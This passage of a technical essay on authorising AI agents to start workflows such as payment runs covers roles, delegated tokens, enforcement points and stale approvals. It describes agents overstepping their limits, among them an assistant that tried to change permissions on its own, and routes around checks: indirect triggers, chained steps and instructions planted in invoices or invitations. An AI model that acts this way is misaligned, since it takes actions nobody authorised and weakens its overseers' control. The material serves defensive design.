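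*GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (Smith, 2026) reports that these rules became generally available on 17 September and that administrators can now apply them to single workflow files. A team can let every contributor run the tests but let only a named group run the deployment workflow, deploy.yml. Access token permissions are less specific. A program that starts a workflow through GitHub's API needs a token with write access to "Actions", which GitHub defines as a permission for the repository, not for individual workflows.

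GitHub also offers an evaluate mode, which records what a rule would have blocked without blocking it, so administrators can test the rule before it disrupts anyone's work. A company could also use these records to measure how often its agents try to start workflows outside their role. None of the published studies of overeager agents includes this figure.

### Constraints on who may approve a run

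The start rule applies to each request separately, but payment controls also depend on who did what earlier in the same run. In *The Specification and Enforcement of Authorization Constraints in Workflow Management Systems* (1999), Bertino, Ferrari and Atluri argue that role-based models can't express such constraints adequately, and they present a language for writing them as clauses in a logic program.

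Their example is a tax refund. A clerk prepares the cheque, and two different managers decide whether to approve it. A third manager must collect the decisions, and a different clerk must then issue or cancel the cheque. Some constraints are static, so software can check them before the run begins. The constraint on which clerk may issue the cheque is dynamic, because it depends on who prepared it.

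The company can use a dynamic constraint to ensure that whoever starts a payment run doesn't approve it. Let starter(r) be the principal that started run r, a run of workflow w. A principal p, working in session s_p, may approve r only if

(approve, w) ∈ perms(s_p) and p ≠ starter(r).

This is more flexible than a static separation rule. A small company could give two managers both permissions and let each approve the runs that the other starts. Unlike dynamic separation of duty, it also applies across sessions. If a manager starts a run, logs out and logs back in as an approver, the constraint still applies because it belongs to the run.

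When agents can start runs, the constraint has to cover more than the starter. Suppose a payments officer who also has the approver role asks an agent with the start permission to make today's payments, and the agent starts the run. The agent is the starter, so the formula would let the officer approve a run she requested. To prevent this, the company can replace starter(r) with a set that contains the agent, the user it acted for and anyone who created a schedule that triggered the run, and refuse approval from every member of that set. The table reserves approval for people because two agents that run on the same language model are hardly independent.

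Constraints can also make a run impossible to finish. If the finance manager is the only approver and starts a run while the payments officer is on holiday, nobody can approve it. Bertino and colleagues provide algorithms that check whether a set of constraints is consistent and assign people to tasks without violating any. The company would be better off discovering the problem before the run starts than when the payment file is waiting to go out.

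### Assembling a run from its steps

Even a correctly defined start permission is useless if the assistant can carry out the workflow's steps separately. Suppose the assistant doesn't have permission to start a payment run, but its developer has given it tools for the individual steps. One lists the approved invoices that are due, another builds a payment file, and a third sends a file to the bank. The assistant can call these tools in order and pay the same suppliers. Because it never asks to start a run, the payment service never checks whether it has the start permission.

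A reviewer who checked the tools one at a time could easily miss this, because building a file does no harm by itself. Microsoft warns in its guidance on identity and access for agents that an agent with access to email, files, tickets and code may look low-risk in each system, but its combined access permits actions that nobody authorised as a whole. It recommends analysing an agent's permissions together.

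A more reliable remedy is to make step permissions valid only inside a properly started run. An agent a may then perform step t in run r only if:

- (perform, t) ∈ perms(s_a);
- the start of r passed the start rule;
- r has reached step t.

Step Functions partly works this way. A program that performs steps can collect only tasks that a running state machine has scheduled, and it reports the result using a token that identifies the task. But this doesn't help if the agent can reach the bank by another route, so the company also has to make sure that the bank connection accepts files only from the payment service and that the agent has no copy of the bank credentials.

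A permission to alter a run can also be as powerful as a permission to start one. If the officer starts a run to pay one supplier and the assistant adds 300 more invoices to it, the outcome is much the same as if the assistant had started its own run. Camunda has separate permissions for modifying a running process and for completing a task in it, so an agent that only supplies reference numbers does not need permission to modify the process.

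An agent with permission to start a workflow shouldn't also be able to change that workflow's definition. If an agent could both start and edit the statement comparison, it could add a payment step and then start the workflow without exceeding its permissions. Camunda warns that permission to deploy new process definitions is equivalent to letting someone execute code on the system remotely.

### Starting a run indirectly

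Events often start workflows without anyone calling a start function. Suppose a colleague has set up the payment service to begin a run whenever an invoice note contains the word "urgent". The assistant in the example, using its seemingly harmless permission to add notes, would then start a payment run by writing "supplier says this is urgent" on invoice 4471, possibly without any model's reasoning having involved making a payment.

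GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* describes how the credential an automated job uses can determine whether its actions start other workflows. For example, a job might add the label "triage" to a newly reported issue. If it uses the standard token that GitHub gives the job, the label starts nothing. If it uses a developer's personal access token, the label starts every workflow that is set to run when a label is added.

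GitHub stops most events raised with the standard token from starting workflows, so that workflows don't set each other off endlessly. But direct requests to start a workflow always work, and when automation opens or updates a pull request (a proposed code change), GitHub creates the runs and holds them until a user with write access approves them. This resembles the proposer role, but a personal access token skips the approval. Developers who give an agent their own token for convenience therefore remove a safeguard they may not know about.

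EventBridge Scheduler, a separate AWS service, can also start a state machine indirectly, on a schedule, either once or repeatedly. AWS's *Using Amazon EventBridge Scheduler to start a Step Functions state machine execution* explains that the schedule uses its own execution role rather than the permissions of whoever created it.

The sample policy in AWS's *Using identity-based policies in EventBridge Scheduler* gives a principal two permissions, CreateSchedule and PassRole, which lets it hand an existing role to a service. The policy doesn't include StartExecution, so the principal can't start a state machine directly. But it can create a schedule that starts one, as long as the account contains a role that the scheduler may use and that has the start permission. The sample lets the principal pass any role in the account to the scheduler. In the table's terms, PassRole is a form of delegation,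 so an agent that can both schedule and delegate hardly needs the start permission.

Workflows can also start other workflows. AWS requires the StartExecution permission on the second state machine, but the first state machine's role holds that permission. An agent with permission to start only the first workflow can therefore cause both to run.

To find out what an agent can really start, an administrator has to follow all of these routes. Let D be the set of workflows that the agent may start directly. Let R be the smallest set that contains

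- every workflow in D;
- every workflow that an event or schedule within the agent's power can set off;
- every workflow that another workflow in R can start.

If the assistant may start only the statement comparison, D has one member. Because of the colleague's rule about urgent notes, R also contains the payment run. The administrator should compare R with the list of workflows the agent is supposed to start. Drawing up R takes some work because triggers are often scattered across several systems, and anyone with the right access can add one.

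The company can also apply the start rule at the trigger. When a note sets off a payment run, the payment service would check whether the note's writer may start one, so the assistant's note would have no effect. GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* describes rules of this form, which let administrators restrict both who can trigger a workflow and which events can trigger it. The service would also check that whoever creates a schedule has the start permission, and check again each time the schedule fires in case they have since lost it.

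### Designing roles for agents

All of this relies on the company knowing which agent made a request. Microsoft recommends that every agent have its own identity, a written purpose and a named human owner responsible for approvals and incident response. If several agents share a password or key, nobody can tell afterwards which one acted, and withdrawing access from one is slow and incomplete.

Microsoft also advises building roles around small tasks, such as "Create a draft ticket", rather than around teams or the organisation chart. By contrast, WSO2's *Access control for agents*, the documentation for a product that manages identities and permissions, suggests an "AI Customer Support Agent" role with access to customer databases, knowledge bases and support tickets. This is closer to the classic definition by Sandhu and colleagues, in which a role is a job function.

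Roles based on job functions are easier to manage, because there are fewer functions than tasks and they change slowly. But finance roles are designed for people who judge when to use each permission. An "accounts-payable agent" role would almost inevitably include payment runs, since accounts-payable staff make them. Task-based roles avoid this, but there are many more of them to maintain. A reasonable compromise is to tightly restrict which workflows an agent can start and give it broader permission to read. Most companies probably have only a few workflows that can do serious harm, so giving each of these its own initiator role wouldn't add many.

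A role can limit which tools an agent is able to use, even when another mechanism chooses the tools for each step. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes agents in which one component writes a plan and another carries it out. It proposes that an agent with a DataReader role should be unable to use a tool that writes or sends anything, even if the plan includes it. If the plan included a payment run that no one had told the agent to start, the run would then fail when the agent tried to carry it out.

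In their proposal, however, the planner assigns the role, and the planner is usually a language model. This recreates the weakness of sessions in which the agent activates its own roles. A planner that wrongly decides to start a payment run could also assign the role that permits it. The role limits the agent only if an administrator has fixed in advance which roles each agent may receive.

Microsoft suggests temporary elevation for work that occasionally needs more authority. The agent keeps one identity and a minimal role, receives an additional role for a specific workflow, and loses it when the workflow finishes. If the company did want the assistant to start Friday's payment run, its software could activate the initiator role at nine o'clock that day and withdraw it after one start or fifteen minutes, whichever came first. An unwanted start would still be possible while the role was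 active, but not at other times. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

Roles also tend to widen without any single decision to widen them. In Microsoft's example, a team gives an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants it more write access than the fixes require. The accounts-payable assistant's role could widen in the same way. The assistant begins as a reader, becomes a proposer, and receives the start permission for a fortnight while the payments officer is on holiday. Nobody removes the permission when she returns. Microsoft recommends regular reviews to remove unused permissions, and new approval whenever a workflow changes materially.

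A role can widen while its text stays the same, so a review of changes to roles wouldn't catch everything. AWS's sample policy for state machines applies to every state machine whose name begins with a given prefix, including any created later. Camunda lets administrators grant permissions on processes that don't exist yet, and advises them to check that a new process doesn't accidentally match an old grant. An agent could gain the right to start a payment run because a developer reused a name. Listing workflows by their exact names prevents the prefix problem, and deleting a workflow's grants along with the workflow prevents the problem of reused names.

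## Establishing who asked for the work

The start rule gives the same result whether a user tells the assistant to start a workflow or only asks it a question. Suppose the company lets the assistant start payment runs for payments officers. On Monday an officer tells it to start today's run, and it does. On Tuesday she asks why invoice 4471 is unpaid, and it starts another run. The assistant's two requests to the payment service have the same agent, user, operation and type of workflow, so the rule has to allow both runs or refuse both, however carefully the company designs its roles. To allow only Monday's run, the payment service also needs the request's origin, meaning who asked for the work and what they asked for.

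Information about who asked for a run has to come from software that the agent doesn't control. A model that wrongly starts a run could also wrongly record that the officer requested it.

### Three ways to identify an agent

An agent can reach the payment service with the user's credentials, under its own identity, or as itself on behalf of a named user.

| Arrangement | What the log shows | What the payment service can refuse |
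|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the officer's credentials | The officer started a run | Only what the officer may not do herself |
| The agent uses its own identity | The assistant started a run | Whatever the assistant's role doesn't cover, whoever asked |
| The agent acts as itself for a named user | The assistant started a run for the officer | Whatever either of them may not do |

When an agent uses the officer's credentials, the receiving service cannot distinguish it from her. This is a form of what *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls impersonation. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, reports that people commonly share their own credentials with agents. It warns that this is particularly harmful in areas such as financial transactions, where an organisation must be able to prove who did what. An agent that runs on the officer's computer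 under her account creates the same problem. The company also can't withdraw the agent's access without locking out the officer.

If the assistant has only its own identity, the log records that an agent acted but not for whom. The assistant's role must also cover everything that any of its users may ask for. If it can start payment runs because officers need them, a clerk can ask for one too, and the payment service will receive a request from an assistant with the right permission. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a trusted program to use its authority for the wrong party.

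When the assistant uses its own identity to act for a named user, the payment service can check both parties, and the clerk's request fails. OpenFGA's *AI Agent Authorization*, the documentation for an access control product, represents this arrangement with a relation called can_act_on_behalf_of, which an administrator can remove without affecting the user's own access. NIST, like Microsoft, wants each agent to have its own identity, and adds that it should be bound to the identity of whoever operates the agent. However, a request that names the officer still doesn't record what she wanted.

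### A delegated request, step by step

Recording what she wanted takes a narrower kind of delegation. Much of the machinery comes from two extensions to OAuth 2.0, a widely used framework for letting one program use another on a person's behalf. Token exchange dates from 2020, and Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, added a way to ask for precisely described permissions. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an article by the product developer Vivek Vuppala, shows how the two could support an employee's request to view a dashboard. Applied to Monday's payment run, the design works like this:

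1. The officer signs in and tells the assistant to start today's run. The company's authorisation server gives her session a token, a signed statement of who she is and what the token allows.
2. The assistant's software sends the server two tokens, one for the officer as subject and one for the assistant as actor. The officer's token may contain a may_act entry that names who can act for her. If the server agrees to the delegation, it issues a new token that identifies both parties. If the software sends only the officer's token, the result can only be impersonation.
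3. The software asks for one action on one resource. Lodderstedt and colleagues give the example of a transfer of €123.50 to a named merchant. A request that lists several actions and several locations covers every combination of them, so the software should list one of each.
4. The company's software shows the officer exactly what the assistant will submit. She confirms it with something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey on her phone. Her confirmation works once and expires if nobody uses it.
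5. The payment service verifies that the caller is the assistant, compares the submitted run with the confirmed record, and starts the run if they match.

The record might contain the following fields.

| Field | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| User | Payments officer | The token's "sub" entry |
| Agent | Accounts-payable assistant | The token's "act" entry |
| Receiving service | Payment service | The token's "aud" entry |
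| Action | Start | The request's "actions" field |
| Resource | Today's payment run: 301 suppliers, €412,600 | The request's "identifier" field and fields the company defines |
| Text shown to the officer | "Pay 301 suppliers a total of €412,600 today" | The company's confirmation software |
| Confirmation | 14:02, by passkey | The company's confirmation software |
| Expiry | 14:12 | The company's confirmation software |
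| Uses left | 1 | The company's confirmation software |

On Tuesday, the assistant's attempt to start a run fails because no confirmed record matches it, even though the assistant and the officer both have the start permission. The assistant could ask the officer to confirm a run, but if she reads the request, she could see that she never asked for the run and decline. If the assistant adds a supplier to Monday's run after she confirms it, the total no longer matches the record and she has to confirm again.

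Single use needs some care when a connection fails. Suppose the payment service starts Monday's run but its reply never reaches the assistant, which tries again. In the design that Biometric Update describes, an identical retry from the same caller returns the original tracking number. That would prevent the company from paying 301 suppliers twice.

The article also describes a real test of an assistant that could file requests for access. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Instead of filing a request, the assistant tried to change the permissions itself, which nobody had told it to do. With a shared administrator account, such a change would look legitimate. In the proposed design, the application recognises the caller as the assistant and refuses, even if the user's sign-in is valid. It then records the refusal and links it to the user's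 original request, in a log that the assistant can't edit.

The two OAuth extensions leave the company to decide what the officer may delegate and whether her sentence was an instruction. Lodderstedt and colleagues say there is no standard way to compare two arbitrary requests, because each service defines its own fields. No general-purpose program can therefore work out whether permission to pay invoice 4471 covers a run that pays 300 other suppliers. The company also has to write the rule for deciding this into the payment service.

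Cancelling the officer's token doesn't necessarily cancel the assistant's. Jones and colleagues treat an exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, and leave it to each implementation whether to pass on a cancellation. Short lifetimes limit the damage, but even a token that lasts one minute, as one of their examples does, leaves enough time to start a payment run.

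All of this also depends on keeping the key that signs the tokens safe. NIST finalised guidance on protecting tokens in September 2026. The guidance cites an attack, described in Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026), in which foreign attackers used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one government agency. Someone with the company's key could make any payment run appear to come from the officer.

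### Runs with no user present

When the assistant starts the finance director's Friday payment run, nobody is signed in to confirm it. The payment service must therefore check that she made the standing rule for the run and still has the authority to keep it in place.

OAuth offers two ways to authorise such a run. The assistant can obtain a token in its own name, and the authorisation server then checks the company's policy for that program instead of a user's consent. Or it can keep a refresh token, which lets it obtain new tokens after the original expires. Jones and colleagues allow servers to issue refresh tokens for work that continues when the user is absent.

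These options behave differently when the director leaves. If the assistant acts in its own name, closing her account doesn't stop the runs, which continue under the rule she wrote. If it relies on a refresh token issued for her, Friday's run may fail once an administrator closes her account, leaving suppliers unpaid, or it may go ahead if nobody has arranged for the closure to cancel the token. She could instead move to another department and lose the role while keeping her account, and neither kind of token necessarily reflects that change.

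It is safer to keep a record for the schedule itself, listing its author, workflow, timing, spending limit and renewal deadline. If the author has lost the role by the next Friday, the run pauses until her successor adopts or deletes the schedule. Biometric Update describes a similar pause for access requests when an employee moves off the relevant account before the request goes through. Since a pause delays payments to suppliers, the company should review the director's schedules when she gives notice instead of waiting for a run to stop.

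Event triggers involve two people's authority. The colleague who set up the rule about urgent notes authorises the rule, but whoever writes the note sets off the run. If the request names only the colleague, the log will show the colleague as responsible for a run that the assistant set off. The request should name both the person who set up the rule and whoever caused the event, so that the payment service can check both.

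### When one agent instructs another

Many systems divide work between an orchestrating agent, which talks to the user and plans, and subagents that carry out parts of the plan. Suppose the company splits its assistant this way and gives only the payments subagent permission to start payment runs. The officer asks why invoice 4471 is unpaid. The orchestrator decides that a payment run would help and tells the subagent, "start today's payment run".

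The subagent receives the orchestrator's task where it would normally find a user's instruction, so a check that sees only the subagent's conversation would treat the task as fully authorised. Anthropic encountered this problem in Claude Code. Its checking model therefore examines the task when the orchestrator delegates it, while it is still recognisable as the orchestrator's choice. Before the results go back, a second check reviews everything the subagent did in case it read planted instructions, but this check only adds a warning.

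Tokens can preserve more of the history. Under the token exchange standard, the subagent's token can name the officer as the subject, the subagent as the current actor and the orchestrator as an earlier actor. But earlier actors are included only for information, and the receiving service must base its decision on the token's main entries and the current actor alone. The payment service would therefore allow the run, since the officer and the subagent both have the start permission. The orchestrator lacks that permission but still gets its payment run by asking the subagent, which makes the subagent a confused deputy.

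The authorisation server can prevent this, because it decides whether to issue the token in the first place. For a user u and a chain of agents 1 to n, it can limit the permissions to those that everyone in the chain holds:

perms(chain) = perms(s_u) ∩ perms(s_1) ∩ … ∩ perms(s_n)

Adding an agent to the chain can then only reduce what the chain may do. Here the result doesn't include (start, payment run), because the orchestrator lacks that permission. If the orchestrator had it, the run would pass this test, and the payment service would also need to require the officer's confirmation. The subagent could pass along a reference to her confirmation but couldn't create one.

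Zhou and Zhang point out that a subagent can also continue after the orchestrator has changed its plan. They describe VERA, a system that represents delegations as a graph and can withdraw one link at a time, so a subagent shared by several officers would keep working for the others when one officer's delegation ended.

### Evidence and authority

Agents read a lot of text that should affect what they do but can't authorise anything. In Zhou and Zhang's example of an assistant that sends a report, a retrieved document may supply facts and a trusted directory may supply evidence of who the authorised recipient is. Neither source's role includes the authority to approve sending the report to anyone else.

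The same distinction applies to payments. A supplier's invoice is evidence of how much the company owes, and a line saying "please pay today" is evidence that the supplier wants its money. The approval mark in the ledger shows that somebody agreed to pay the invoice, but it isn't an instruction to start a payment run now. If a clerk writes that the finance director has agreed to a run, that is a reason to confirm with the director. In each case, the agent should check which principal the words come from and whether that principal may start the workflow, however convincing the words are.

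Naming the user in the request doesn't fully solve the confused deputy problem. The officer might ask for a summary of a supplier's invoice that contains a planted instruction to start a payment run. If the assistant follows that instruction, its request names someone who has the start permission, so it satisfies the start rule. The payment service blocks the run only if it also requires her confirmation.

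Keeping untrusted text away from the component that makes the decision can also withhold information that the component needs. Anthropic's checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' results, so instructions planted in those results can't reach it directly. But if the agent acts on a job number that the user never mentioned, the checking model can't determine whether the number came from a query or the agent made it up. A payment service can check an invoice number more easily because it can look the number up in the ledger itself.

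According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, US guidance published by NIST and two other agencies in October 2026 counts an action as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. A payment run that an agent starts because of text planted by an attacker therefore counts as instructed. This definition helps investigators distinguish outside attacks from cases where the agent departed from its instructions on its own. It would be the wrong test for access control, because the attacker has no more authority over payments than the agent does.

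### Standards, drafts and proposals

Token exchange and rich authorisation requests are Proposed Standards of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Neither was written specifically for AI agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools, has an authorisation specification based on OAuth 2.1. Zhou and Zhang call it an emerging industry standard and say it covers authentication and broad scopes but not fine-grained operations.

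Other work is at an earlier stage. South and others proposed authenticated delegation in 2025. Zhou and Zhang describe such proposals as linking users, agents and permission scopes through identity protocols. Two Internet-Drafts, which are working documents and not standards, address gaps in token exchange. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way for several kinds of token to represent an agent acting for a user. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes common rules for preserving and verifying the chain of actors when a task passes through several agents.

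The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used sign-in standards, published a white paper on AI and identity in October 2025. In comments to NIST the following March, one of its community groups described a mismatch between the fine-grained answers that agent systems expect from identity software and the software that organisations have deployed (OpenID Foundation, 2026).

NIST's own work began with a concept paper from its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) drew more than 600 responses. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, says standards are normally much more mature when the centre starts this kind of project. He says most respondents wanted to adapt existing standards, though some wanted new ones.

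*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on NIST's blog in October 2026, sets out ten principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that they make every agent traceable to whoever launched it and separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try. They also treat the confused deputy as a problem that no single control solves. The principles are a starting point for a practice guide with worked examples, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet them.

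The project also aims to track where user prompts and data come from, which a payment service would need to tell an officer's instruction from a supplier's text. But as Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes, the project doesn't yet cover external agents from untrusted sources. If a supplier's agent writes to the company's assistant about invoice 4471, the company will have to decide for itself how to identify the sender.

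## Checking the request before anything runs

A record of who asked for a payment run protects the company only if some component compares it with the request and can stop the run. When the assistant responds to the payments officer's question on Tuesday by trying to start a run, the company can refuse without loss until the payment service acts on the tool call.

### From the model's output to the effect

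The decision point decides whether to allow a request, and the enforcement point carries out that decision. CheckAccess is a decision point, so the program that called it must enforce a refusal by not starting the run. Separating decisions from enforcement lets the company write its rules once and apply them in several places.

Suppose the assistant's role includes the start permission. Tuesday's request then goes through five steps:

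1. Interception: the enforcement point receives the tool call before the payment service creates anything.
2. Collection: it gathers the agent and user from the token, the type of workflow, the proposed payments and any confirmation from the officer. It takes none of these from the model's own account of events.
3. Decision: the decision point applies the start rule, which the request passes, and then looks for a matching confirmation. It finds none and returns a refusal.
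4. Enforcement: the enforcement point holds back the call and sends the assistant an error.
5. Record: it logs the request, the decision and the rule behind it, where the assistant can't edit them.

*Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) gives a similar sequence as an algorithm, which logs the decision before the tool runs and the outcome afterwards. If the payment service crashes halfway through a run, the log still contains the decision that allowed the run. The algorithm also keeps a history of earlier calls, which a rule could use to limit the number of runs per day.

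Several recent designs allow a third answer besides yes and no. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "review", which sends a lawful but consequential action to a person and stores that person's decision with the agent's proposal. The payment service could hold a request this way until the officer confirms or rejects it.

If the decision point fails to answer, the enforcement point should refuse the request but log a failure rather than a denial. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, used language models as decision points, asking them whether written evidence authorised an operation. In one run, the small model Qwen3.5-9B let through none of 80 forbidden requests, but it correctly refused only 22 of them. The other 58 were blocked because the software couldn't read the model's answers. It also let through only 10 of 80 lawful requests.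 Forcing the answers into a fixed format raised that to 71. Both versions blocked every forbidden request, so a company that measured only that would have seen no difference between them.

### Four places for the check

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, compares possible positions for the enforcement point. It finds that a check close to the resource has more power to stop the action but less information about the task than a check close to the model. The table applies this comparison to the payment run and adds another position, the prompt, where many developers write their first restrictions.

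| Place | What it can see | What it misses | If the model tries to start a run anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | The conversation | Changes that nobody has told the model about | The run starts |
| Agent framework | The conversation, the tool and the values passed to it | Calls made outside the framework | The framework blocks the call, unless the agent has another route |
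| Gateway in front of the tools | The caller's token, the tool and the values | The reason for the call, and any route around the gateway | The gateway blocks the call, unless the agent has another route |
| Payment service | Every start, and the current state of each run | The conversation, unless the request carries a record of it | The run doesn't start |

A prompt might tell the assistant that it only answers enquiries and must never start a payment run. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this a "Pretty Please" policy. Such a prompt can help the model choose a suitable plan, but it doesn't enforce the restriction. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) adds that the prompt relies on the same model that reads untrusted text to follow the restriction, so a planted instruction that misleads the model can also disable the restriction.

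The agent framework is the program that runs the agent's loop. In *Agentao* (2026), the framework takes the tool, its arguments, the current state and the policy, and returns allow, deny or ask. It combines rules from several sources so that a broad permission can't override a restriction set for one session. A check in the framework can take the officer's question into account. But if the assistant can also run commands on a computer that holds the payment service's credentials, it can call the service without going through the framework.

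*If Agents Were Angels* places the check in a gateway, a separate program between the agent and its tools. The owner of the data sets the maximum permissions, and a second party sets a policy for each agent that can only narrow them. For example, the finance director could cap every agent's payment runs at €50,000, and whoever configures an agent could lower its cap but not raise it.

Surapani and colleagues illustrate the limits of a gateway with a calendar assistant asked to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains planted text telling the assistant to send salary information to an outside address. When the assistant tries to send the email, a gateway at the email service receives a valid token and an external recipient. It has to refuse all external mail or let this message through, because the call doesn't include the fact that an invitation prompted it. A framework that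 tracks where values come from could distinguish this message from legitimate external mail.

The payment service has the least context, but every run has to start there, including runs triggered by a schedule or an event. If the company can build only one check, it should build it there and include the officer's confirmation in each request, because the service has no access to the conversation. A second check in the framework is still worthwhile because it can stop a mistaken start earlier and return the reason to the assistant.

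### Roles described only in text

Some developers rely on the prompt alone. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measured how well that works by giving three models 200 tasks designed to tempt them into using a tool outside their role, such as asking an analytics agent for a refund. Each model had between 71 and 182 tools to choose from. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which each model chose a forbidden tool.

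| Model | No guidance | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Forbidden tools removed by a gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5 | 37.0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5 | 11.5 | 0 |

The prompt in the middle column also forbade every tool not on the list. Claims of seniority were especially effective against Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose a forbidden tool in 22% of the tasks that included such a claim. The zeros in the last column are guaranteed because a model can't choose a tool that isn't offered.

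These rates probably overstate the problem for current agents. Two of the models are small, all three are less capable than the best current models, and the test forced them to choose a tool. In a separate set of 100 requests that the permitted tools couldn't satisfy, Claude Haiku 4.5 was free to do nothing. It made no tool call in 99% of cases, even though only the written list restrained it.

Newer models can judge written permissions well when that is their only task. Jing and colleagues tested models as reviewers on 1,215 requests drawn from public examples for two access control systems, OpenFGA and Cedar. Qwen3.5-27B was right on 99.1% of them, wrongly approving one request and wrongly denying ten. Qwen3.5-9B was right on 69.4% and approved 261 of the 448 forbidden requests. The access control systems supplied the correct answers, so where a company already has its rules in this form,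 a model can at best match ordinary software.

An agent that follows instructions can still act on outdated facts. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, gave five models tasks whose prompts stated the authorisation rule, then changed the facts behind the permission while the models worked. Timely notice of the change prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma. Without notice, all five usually finished the task without authority, even when they could have looked up the change.

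### Losing restrictions on the way to execution

An agent can take an action that nobody approved even when every component applies its own rule correctly. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy correctly records the summary and the recipient, but the system then issues the agent a general credential to send mail. The mail service verifies that the credential is genuine and would deliver any document to anyone.

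Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a formula. Let P be the approved policy, M(P) the credentials and rules that implement it, and E(M(P)) everything those controls allow to happen. The function α translates these effects into the policy's own terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits. Then:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

The controls must allow only what the policy permits. In the email example, the controls allow a message to Bob, but the policy doesn't. For Monday's payment run, the officer confirmed 301 payments totalling €412,600. If the only permission in the assistant's token is "start payment run", and the payment service doesn't look up her confirmation, the controls allow a run of any size.

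Shi and Mou (2026), in *When Approval Becomes Execution*, traced this kind of loss through an agent's tool calls. They used a simulated office from a security competition, with separate services for documents and approvals. The agent's tasks were to export one confidential document and to read two. In the successful runs, the document service first refused the request and indicated that authorisation was required. The agent then obtained a token from the approval service, presented it to the document service, and got the document.

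They ran 23 further experiments locally. In the original set-up, the agent obtained and used an approval token in all nine runs and completed the exact task in eight. In the ninth, it used the token to read the document, then called the wrong function instead of exporting it. Four variants each removed one part of the instructions, and each succeeded in all three of its runs. Two tests that didn't involve documents failed.

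The token was genuine and named an approver and a broad type of resource. But the logs contain no sign that the document service compared the approval with the operation it was about to perform. Shi and Mou list six fields that this comparison needs. Here they are for a payment run.

| Field | What the payment service should check |
|---|---|
| Requester | The assistant is acting for the officer named in the approval |
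| Approver | The person who approved the run has the authority to do so |
| Resource | The approval covers today's run and no other |
| Action | It covers starting the run, not just viewing it |
| Destination | The money goes to the suppliers and bank accounts in the approved file |
| Purpose | The run serves the instruction that the officer gave |

The study is small. It covers only three document tasks in one simulated environment, and the researchers played the attacker. It doesn't show how common the fault is in real companies. Shi and Mou also didn't test whether checking all six fields would stop the agent, although a service that enforced them should refuse a mismatched approval no matter how the agent got it. Software can compare the first five fields fairly easily, but purpose is harder to check because an agent can copy a plausible reason into the request.

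### Between the check and the effect

A correct decision can also go out of date. Suppose the officer confirms Monday's run at 14:02 and the payment service queues it until 14:10. At 14:05 she finds a mistake and withdraws her confirmation. If the service checks the request only when it joins the queue, the run goes ahead without her approval. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

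The gap between checking a request and acting on it is longer for agents than for most software. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains that after an agent controlling a web browser looks at a page, the model takes seconds or longer to choose an action, and the page may change in that time. Approvals can wait much longer. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a review of 39 papers, Rashidi (2026) identifies a recurring fault in which a system checks authorisation once and trusts it forever.

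Software makers have already had to fix such faults. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security advisories for three agent products. In 12 cases the approval didn't cover what the agent did, and in five it remained valid after a change that should have cancelled it, such as a rewritten script.

A second check is useful only if it covers the right facts. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a live test in which one session read a file and queued a change to it, and a second session then saved a newer version. When the software released the queued change, it rechecked the principal, the file's location, the type of operation and the version of the permission. It didn't check whether the file had changed, so it overwrote the newer version. This single run shows that the fault is possible, but not how often it occurs.

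The same mistake could happen with the officer's confirmation, which lists 301 suppliers and a total but no bank accounts. If someone changes a supplier's bank details at 14:05, the number of suppliers and the total still match, and the money goes to the new account. The confirmation should therefore also identify the exact version of the payment file.

Santos-Grueiro proposes a stricter rule, commit-time authorisation, which applies at the last moment when the system can still withhold the effect. In simplified form, for a run r and a set C of approvals:

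allow(r) ⇔ there is one J in C such that live(J), current(J) and covers(J, r)

The approval J must not have lapsed or been withdrawn, the facts it relied on must still hold, and it must cover this exact run. A single approval must pass every test. Suppose the officer confirms a first draft of the run, then a clerk corrects an invoice, which produces a second draft. The officer confirms that too, but withdraws the second confirmation after spotting an error. If the service checked separately whether any confirmation is live and whether any confirmation matches the current draft, both checks would pass, because the first confirmation is live and the second matches, and the service would pay the draft she rejected.

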